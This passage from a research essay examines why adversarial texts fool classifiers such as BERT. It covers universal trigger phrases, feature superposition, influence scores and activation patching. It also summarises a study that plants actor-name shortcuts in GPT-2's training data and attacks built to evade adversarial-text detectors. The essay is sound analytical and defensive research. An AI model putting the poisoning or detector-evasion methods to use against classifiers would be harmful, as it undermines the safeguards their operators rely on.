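where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about the other, and *β* sets the cost of keeping information about the input. On IMDB, AG News and short film-review sentences, the method made the models considerably more robust and hardly reduced their accuracy on unaltered text.

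The gain in robustness agrees with the account of non-robust features. The small loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because discarding highly predictive features should make the model worse on ordinary text unless the remaining features carry the same information. The bottleneck might instead work by making the representation less sensitive to small changes of every kind. One could distinguish these explanations by listing the words whose effect on the prediction fell most and checking whether they predict the labels in the training data.

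Universal triggers, short phrases that change a model's answer when added to almost any text of a given class, test more directly for a shared feature. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searched for triggers that read like natural text, using an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The triggers found on an LSTM trained on short film-review sentences reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier for the same task by 14% to 51%, and that of an LSTM trained on IMDB by 18% to 34%.

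A trigger phrase that works on many inputs and across models or datasets is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the transfer of individual altered texts. But a trigger adds words to the text, and if those words express dislike, a model that lowers its rating of the review may be responding sensibly. The result also doesn't show that misspellings and synonyms exploit the same features as triggers.

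It is easy to test whether a trigger works because of a regularity in the training data, as in the "nobody" example. Researchers could rewrite or remove training pairs until the word appears equally often with each label, retrain the model, and add the trigger again. If the trigger still works, the model must be relying on something else, such as an association from pretraining.

### Interference between features

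A newer explanation concerns how a network stores features, whatever those features are. A layer with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more features than this by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction *v*ᵢ (scaled to length 1), then reading feature *j* from the layer gives

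*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), summed over all other features *i*

Interference is the sum of the other active features' effects on the reading. It is usually small because few features are present in any one input, but an attacker can activate many features that all push the reading in the same direction.

Suppose a network must identify the largest of the numbers 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 but can store them in only two dimensions. It stores the first and third in opposite directions on one axis, and the second and fourth in opposite directions on the other. The first number then reads as 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the second as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the network answers correctly. An attacker changes each number by 0.03, to 0.97, 0.93, 0.13 and 0.07. The readings become 0.84 and 0.86, so the network picks the second number, although the first is still the largest. Half of the shift between the readings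 came from changes to the third and fourth numbers, which don't affect whether the first is larger than the second. If each number had its own dimension, the attacker could change the answer only by making another number the largest.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a task of this kind. A gradient search found attacks that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

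They also tested whether interference explains transfer. Features that often occur together tend to take directions that interfere less, so correlations in the training data limit how a network can arrange its features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained with different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference, because the attack depends only on the angles between the features.

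The evidence from realistic image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The network with the two-dimensional layer classified 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with the ten-dimensional layer. Strong weight decay also raised the correlation without any narrowing. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial errors but not necessary.

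Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They could not vary superposition in a full-sized image network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. At the last stage of a ResNet-18, a many-step gradient attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, so adversarial images do not always activate many more features.

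This account is hard to apply to a text classifier because the tests on image networks measure overlap between the classes at the output. IMDB has only two classes and MultiNLI three, so a layer of 768 dimensions can easily represent them without overlap. Any interference that matters would have to arise earlier, among features that represent words, topics or grammar, and one would first have to identify those features. The account does fit the idea that fooled texts lie away from ordinary ones, because an attack by interference combines features that rarely occur together in natural text.

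In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied interference between features in language models. They used sparse autoencoders on two small models, GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M, to look for pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Strengthening one feature made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. They then took pairs that interfered in both models and tested them on larger Llama and Gemma models, either by altering the models' internal vectors or by placing text that activates one feature before the prompt. The larger models' predictions shifted as expected.

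This is the most relevant evidence for text because some patterns of interference appear in models of different sizes and from different developers. But Gong and colleagues measured changes in next-word predictions, which are not necessarily errors. The results of their most effective method, which used gradients from words that activate a feature, also weaken the explanation, because the effects were about ten times as large but no longer depended much on the amount of overlap.

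Sparse autoencoders also may not find the features that a network actually uses. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones. They reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers have changed it and measured the effect on the network's behaviour. For adversarial text, this would mean finding a feature that an attack activates in many of the reviews that fool BERT, suppressing it, and checking whether BERT's answers return to normal.

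### Training examples that recur

Influence scores are another way to look for a common source. Tonni and Dras print four altered texts. For two of them, the "digit of speech" pair and the "shopping words" pair, the second most harmful training pair is the same one, about promotional material and the "uniformed services". Both are word-level cases, and that training pair is not among the three most harmful for either character-level case.

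This is unlikely to be chance, since two random lists of three from 6,000 training pairs would share a pair about once in 670 comparisons. But influence scores aren't random, and a pair that BERT fits badly can rank highly for almost any input, a problem that *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) also points out.

The pair's content supports this more ordinary explanation. It looks like an entailment, and both altered texts were entailments that BERT no longer recognised. If Tonni and Dras computed the scores with BERT's predicted labels, a badly fitted entailment pair could easily count as harmful to both predictions, because extra weight on it would make BERT favour entailment. The same pair might then be harmful to many unaltered texts that BERT correctly labels neutral or contradiction. It ranks 5,819th and 2,835th out of 6,000 among the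 neighbours of the two altered texts, so it does not especially resemble either.

Counting over many inputs could separate training pairs that contribute specifically to adversarial errors from those that are influential for most inputs. One would list the ten most harmful training pairs for each of 5,000 adversarial texts and 5,000 unaltered ones, then count how often each pair appears in each group. If the lists were random, each of 6,000 candidate pairs would appear in about eight lists per group. A pair that appeared in 400 adversarial lists and 390 unaltered ones would be influential in general, while one that appeared in 400 adversarial lists and 20 unaltered ones could indicate a shared weakness. If the scores use the predicted label, counting the most helpful pairs in the same way would find examples that support the wrong answers.

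The result depends on which unaltered texts one chooses:

- They should have the same predicted labels as the adversarial texts. Otherwise the count may only show that texts labelled "contradiction" and texts labelled "entailment" have different influential examples.
- Some of them should be texts that BERT gets wrong without any attack. A training pair that recurs for these too contributes to BERT's errors in general, and its link to the attack would be weak.
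- They should not all be the originals of the adversarial texts. An original and its altered copy share most of their words, so their lists may overlap for that reason alone. When Han and colleagues deleted a word of median importance from an inference pair, 84% of its 100 most influential training examples stayed the same.

Repeating the count with relative influence, which cancels the size of the training residual, would show how much of the recurrence comes from badly fitted examples. The model would also need to be retrained several times. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) warns that an example's influence can change considerably with the model's design, the rest of the training set or even the random seed. A pair that recurs in only one trained BERT may help explain that model's errors, but not why the same texts fool another.

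Even for ordinary inputs, the same training examples often rank as the most influential. In the digit test by Barshan and colleagues, each training image that ranked first did so for nearly four digits on average, but only about 1.2 with relative influence. A limited literature search found no study that compared such counts for adversarial and unaltered texts. Tonni and Dras calculated the scores needed for a first comparison when they built their detector.

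## Whether the differences found cause the misclassification

Misspelling "appropriate" as "appr0priate" in a review could move the review's representation away from those of ordinary reviews. It could also remove a word that had contributed to BERT's positive classification. Even if the missing word caused the error, a detector would find an unusual representation in every misclassified review. To show that the unusual representation is itself a cause, one has to change only that representation and see whether BERT's classification changes.

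### The texts left out of the comparison

Detection studies usually compare two groups of texts that differ both in whether they were altered and in whether the classifier got them right. Tonni and Dras, for example, used only originals that BERT classified correctly and altered texts that it misclassified. Their IMDB counts show how many reviews this leaves out.

| IMDB test reviews | BERT right | BERT wrong |
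|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23,226 (used) | 1,774 (left out) |
| Character-level attack | 10,927 (left out) | 12,299 (used) |
| Word-level attack | 13,599 (left out) | 9,627 (used) |

A detector can score 100% on the groups marked "used" by responding either to alterations or to wrong predictions, so the score doesn't show which it responds to. A detector that responds to alterations will also flag altered reviews that BERT still classifies correctly, while one that responds to wrong predictions will also flag BERT's mistakes on unaltered reviews.

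Reviews on which the attack failed are an imperfect control because BERT may have been more certain of them from the start. A fairer control for each misclassified review is another altered version of the same review, with about as many changed words, that BERT still classifies correctly. The attack program produces such versions during its search and discards them.

Two studies of language models compare harmful changes with harmless ones. Both used GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and neither chose its changes to fool the model. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) took 677 problems and either renamed the characters or reformatted the numbers, for example writing "$5" as "5 dollars". The three models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, went from a right answer to a wrong one on 29% to 45% of the problems.

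At every layer, they converted the model's vector into a next-token prediction and noted the first layer at which the two versions of a problem led to different predictions. When the answer flipped, the predictions diverged about two layers earlier on average, for example at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 in Mistral-7B. The first diverging layer separated flipped problems from the rest with an AUC of only 54% to 61%. An index of how steadily the divergence grew from layer to layer did best on Mistral-7B, with an AUC of 68%. Under their definition of a flip, the rest also includes problems that the model got wrong in both versions, which makes the comparison less clear.

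Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, altered text with random typos, scanning errors, sound-alike words and similar changes, then measured the cosine distance between the representations of the original and altered versions at each layer. At layer 14 of Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, most kinds of harmful change had moved the representation barely further than harmless ones. Near the last layer, the gap was 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random harmful change would move the representation further than a random harmless one only 61% to 66% of the time.

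The size of the shift was also a poor guide to which model would fail. With three other kinds of typo, Llama-3-8B's last-layer representation moved at least four times as far as Phi-3.5's, but Llama lost only 10–13% of its correct answers, compared with 28–40% for Phi-3.5.

These separations are far weaker than the ones detectors of adversarial text achieve. The design of the detection studies probably explains part of the difference, but how much is uncertain because these models were solving arithmetic problems and faced no attacker.

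Neither study covers unaltered texts that the model gets wrong, because both measure the shift between two versions of a text, and an unaltered text has only one. Mahalanobis distance, LID and NNIF's ranks and distances can be computed for a single text, so the missing control would only require running the finished detector on BERT's 1,774 ordinary mistakes. If it flagged most of them, it would be detecting errors in general, which might be more useful in practice but would explain nothing specific to attacks.

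### Restoring part of the original representation

Activation patching changes a representation directly. One runs the model on the original text and stores its activations, the numbers that its components compute. One then runs the altered text, replaces some of its activations with the stored ones, and lets the model finish. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, lists causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention as other names for the method. It measures success by the share of the original behaviour that returns:

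share restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_original − Δ_altered)

For a classifier, Δ can be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. Suppose Δ is 3 for the original review and −1 for the altered one. A patch that raises the altered review's Δ to 2 reverses three-quarters of the drop and corrects the answer, while one that raises it to only −0.2 reverses a fifth of the drop and leaves the answer wrong.

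An informative patch restores only part of a layer, such as the vectors of the replaced word, the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) or the property that a detector measures. If all the vectors in a layer come from the original text, BERT will always give the original answer, because it computes each layer from the one below. That result is guaranteed, so it doesn't show what caused the error. The same is true of swapping the vector at the penultimate layer, where a single vector represents the text.

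The two-class example used for the Mahalanobis distance, with class means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a vertical boundary through 0, shows how such a test could turn out. An attack moves a text from (1, 0) to (−1, 1.5), which puts it in the wrong class and raises its squared distance to the nearest mean from 0.25 to 9.25. Resetting only the vertical position gives (−1, 0), an ordinary point that is still in the wrong class. Resetting only the horizontal position gives (1, 1.5), which is in the right class but still has a squared distance of 9.25. A detector would be correct to flag the attacked text, but the vertical shift that makes it unusual did not cause the error.

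The two effects may be less distinct in BERT's lower layers, because the layers above can turn an unusual vector into a wrong class. The test therefore needs to be run on a real model.

Word-level attacks suit patching better than misspellings do. If "figure" and "digit" are each one token, swapping them leaves every other word in its position, so each vector in the altered text has a counterpart in the original. A misspelling such as "warDmth" may split into several tokens, which shifts the positions of the later words.

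### A pathway that carries a planted error

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, patched a sentiment classifier whose weakness they had created. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on excerpts from IMDB reviews after adding one actor's name to some negative reviews and another's to some positive ones. Adding the "negative" name to a positive review doesn't change the correct label, so the edit is much like a word-level attack.

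The model was correct on 83.1% of positive reviews with a random name and 63.5% with the planted name. Eshuijs and colleagues chose random names with the same number of tokens as the planted one so that the texts would line up. While the model read a review with a random name, they inserted activations from the planted name along one pathway from the first layer to a few attention heads near the output. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 72.1%, so this pathway alone reproduced 57% of the drop. On negative reviews, where the planted name makes the right answer more likely, it reproduced 69% of the gain.

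Switching off the attention heads responsible also greatly reduced the effect of the planted names and did little harm to the rest of the classification. These interventions show that the activations produced some of the errors. However, training had taught the model a single strong association with a name. An attacker who substitutes synonyms exploits whatever weaknesses the model has, and these may not share a pathway.

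### When almost any disturbance corrects the answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh tried to repair errors that had not been deliberately planted. For 60 flipped problems per model, they put back the original vectors at the positions where the two versions of the problem differed, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer for 43 problems in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that Llama's errors pass through a few components, while those of the other two models are spread across many.

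Their other results make this less certain. When they set the output of one feed-forward block to zero, which supplies no information from the original problem, Llama returned to the right answer on 46 of the 60 problems and Qwen on 29. They counted a problem as recovered if this worked at any layer, so each problem had around 30 chances. If zeroing a block corrects as many answers as restoring the original vectors, a successful patch is weak evidence of where the error arose.

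Adversarial texts can be just as fragile. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) used TextFooler to attack a small convolutional classifier on 1,000 AG News items, then replaced random words with synonyms. This restored many correct predictions, and accuracy on unaltered items stayed high. The paper's explanation is that the attacker's words depend on one another and random changes break the combination. But a text just across a decision boundary would also behave this way.

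A patch that fails to restore an answer can also mislead. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" changes the order of the tokens, so the patch may put a vector in the wrong place. Labiosa and colleagues checked for this by first restoring every layer at once, which should bring back nearly all the correct answers, and they trusted only models that recovered at least 80% of them. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 67%, so the zero that Han, Rizk and Santosh found for the same model may be partly due to the procedure.

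A patch can also fail because other activations carry the same information as the patched ones. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected 62 of BERT's 9,216 activations for their value in telling AI-written text from human writing. In one human-written news article, replacing them with values from an AI-written article raised the estimated probability of AI authorship from 0.7% to 65.4%. But the same kind of replacement changed the classification of only 47 of 750 texts because of this redundancy. An unsuccessful patch therefore doesn't prove that the patched activations are irrelevant, since even activations that carry a strong signal may have little effect on the classification by themselves.

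### The largest shift and the most effective repair

Labiosa and colleagues used a patch of random noise to control for the effect of arbitrary disturbance. In Qwen2.5-14B, restoring a layer in the first third of the network recovered 73.1% of the lost answers, restoring one in the last third recovered 42.3%, and the noise patch recovered 20.5%. About a fifth of the errors could therefore be corrected without information from the original text.

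They also compared how far each layer's representation shifted with how much restoring it helped. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoration tended to help least in the layers that had shifted furthest, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

Early patches probably also have an advantage because all later layers then work from restored vectors. A late patch leaves the earlier layers' results for the altered problem unchanged, and the model uses them again as it generates its solution. In Llama, where the shift grows with depth, this alone could produce a negative correlation. Still, a large shift at the last layer, which is what GPS measures, is poor evidence that the error began there.

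Han, Rizk and Santosh ran the test most relevant to detectors, which look for a difference that many altered texts share. They calculated the average difference between the vectors of original and altered problems and added it back as a correction. This repaired 12.2% of the flipped answers in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. At least for these changes, about nine in ten errors remained, so most of what went wrong was probably specific to the individual problem.

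### Blaming a component without changing it

Some studies attribute errors to a component without intervening on it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how GPT-2 Small predicts the last letter of acronyms such as "Chief Executive Officer (CEO)". They first patched the attention heads on ordinary acronyms and found three that mattered most for the task. They then used gradients to search for third words that made the model predict the wrong letter, and collected 1,000 such cases. Words beginning with A or S were heavily over-represented.

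To find the source, they used logit attribution, which calculates how much each head adds to the score of any letter. This is possible because each head adds a vector to a running total from which the model computes its scores. On the words beginning with A, all three heads favoured wrong letters. Head 10.10 did so most strongly, usually favouring Q.

This shows which head contributed most to the wrong score, but not that the model would have been right if head 10.10 had behaved normally. Later components respond to that head's output, and other heads also favoured wrong letters. Patching head 10.10 with its output from a correctly completed acronym would test whether the model would then be right. Replacing the third word also changes the correct letter, so these cases are closer to ordinary mistakes than to adversarial examples whose label stays the same.

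### Retraining without the blamed examples

The corresponding test for influence scores starts with an altered text that BERT misclassifies. Researchers can calculate the scores using the wrong label BERT predicted, remove the 100 training examples that most support that label, retrain BERT and check whether it still misclassifies the text. For comparison, they can remove 100 random examples with the same labels. BERT should also keep its accuracy on ordinary texts, since otherwise the removal may have damaged the model in general.

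The comparison with random removal is essential because retraining with a new seed, with nothing removed, already corrected about 70% of the word-level errors in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If retraining after a removal also corrected 70% of them, the removal would have shown no effect. One solution is to study only texts that fool several BERT models trained with different seeds, since retraining alone should rarely correct errors on those texts.

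Changing the labels of the blamed examples is a much stronger intervention than removing them. Suppose BERT gives a negative review a 5% probability of being positive, so its residual is 0.05. Removing the review takes that 0.05 out of training. Relabelling it as positive changes the residual to −0.95, a change 20 times as large. Relabelling makes sense if the original label was wrong. If the label was right, relabelling teaches BERT something false, which may be why its answer changes.

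Tonni and Dras do not report a removal test, so it is unclear whether the training pairs that NNIF selected contributed to BERT's errors. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov ran a removal test on BERT, but they used unaltered texts.

Eshuijs and colleagues provide indirect evidence, because they controlled how many training reviews contained the planted names. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. The effect also depended on how consistently the names appeared with the same sentiment. When 0.1% of the training reviews contained the names and a fifth of those had the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points.

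Here the training examples clearly caused the errors. But Eshuijs and colleagues knew the cause and measured its effect, whereas influence scores are used to find an unknown cause from a single error. Their design could test whether influence scores can do this. One would calculate the scores for the reviews that the planted name caused the model to misclassify, check whether the planted training reviews rank at the top, and retrain without the top-ranked ones. If a method failed this test, there would be little reason to trust its explanation of "digit of speech".

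### Errors without the signal

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can search for an input that fools the classifier while keeping the measurement in its normal range. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks had already overcome many earlier defences, at least partially.

Each success shows that the classifier can err even when the signal is normal. The signal may still have contributed to other errors, but showing that it caused a particular one would still require changing the signal for that input.

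Ordinary attacks already produce such counterexamples. NNIF did not detect the misspelled text about a computer company's price guarantee, although that text had fooled BERT. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on images, an attack that stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake produced a much weaker LID signal than one that continued past that point.

Defenders can reply that evasion is harder in practice than in principle. Cohen and colleagues support this with their own attack on NNIF, which they tested on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also ran the other detectors on the resulting images.

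| Detection accuracy (%) | Ordinary CW attack | Attack aimed at NNIF |
|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 93.45 | 90.99 |
| LID | 91.43 | 89.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.70 | 92.29 |
| NNIF | 91.95 | 90.81 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude from the loss of about one point that NNIF is robust. But the attack did more harm to DkNN and LID, which it was not designed to evade, so it was probably a poor attack on NNIF, and a better one might succeed. They explain that they could not compute gradients through the search for nearest neighbours and had to use a substitute. Their attacker also didn't know the detector's learned weights.

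The rise for the Mahalanobis detector is more encouraging for defenders. Making an image look normal by one measure made it slightly easier to detect by another, so an attacker who must evade several measures has a harder task. The task may be harder still with text, because an attacker can't adjust a representation by tiny amounts.

How hard it is to evade the detector could be evidence about causes. If most attacks failed to change BERT's answer when they had to keep the signal normal, with the same limit on altered words, the signal and the error would be closely linked in that model. Both could still result from a common source, such as the large edits that some texts require. Even so, the share of attacks that still succeed is better evidence about cause than the detector's accuracy on those attacks.
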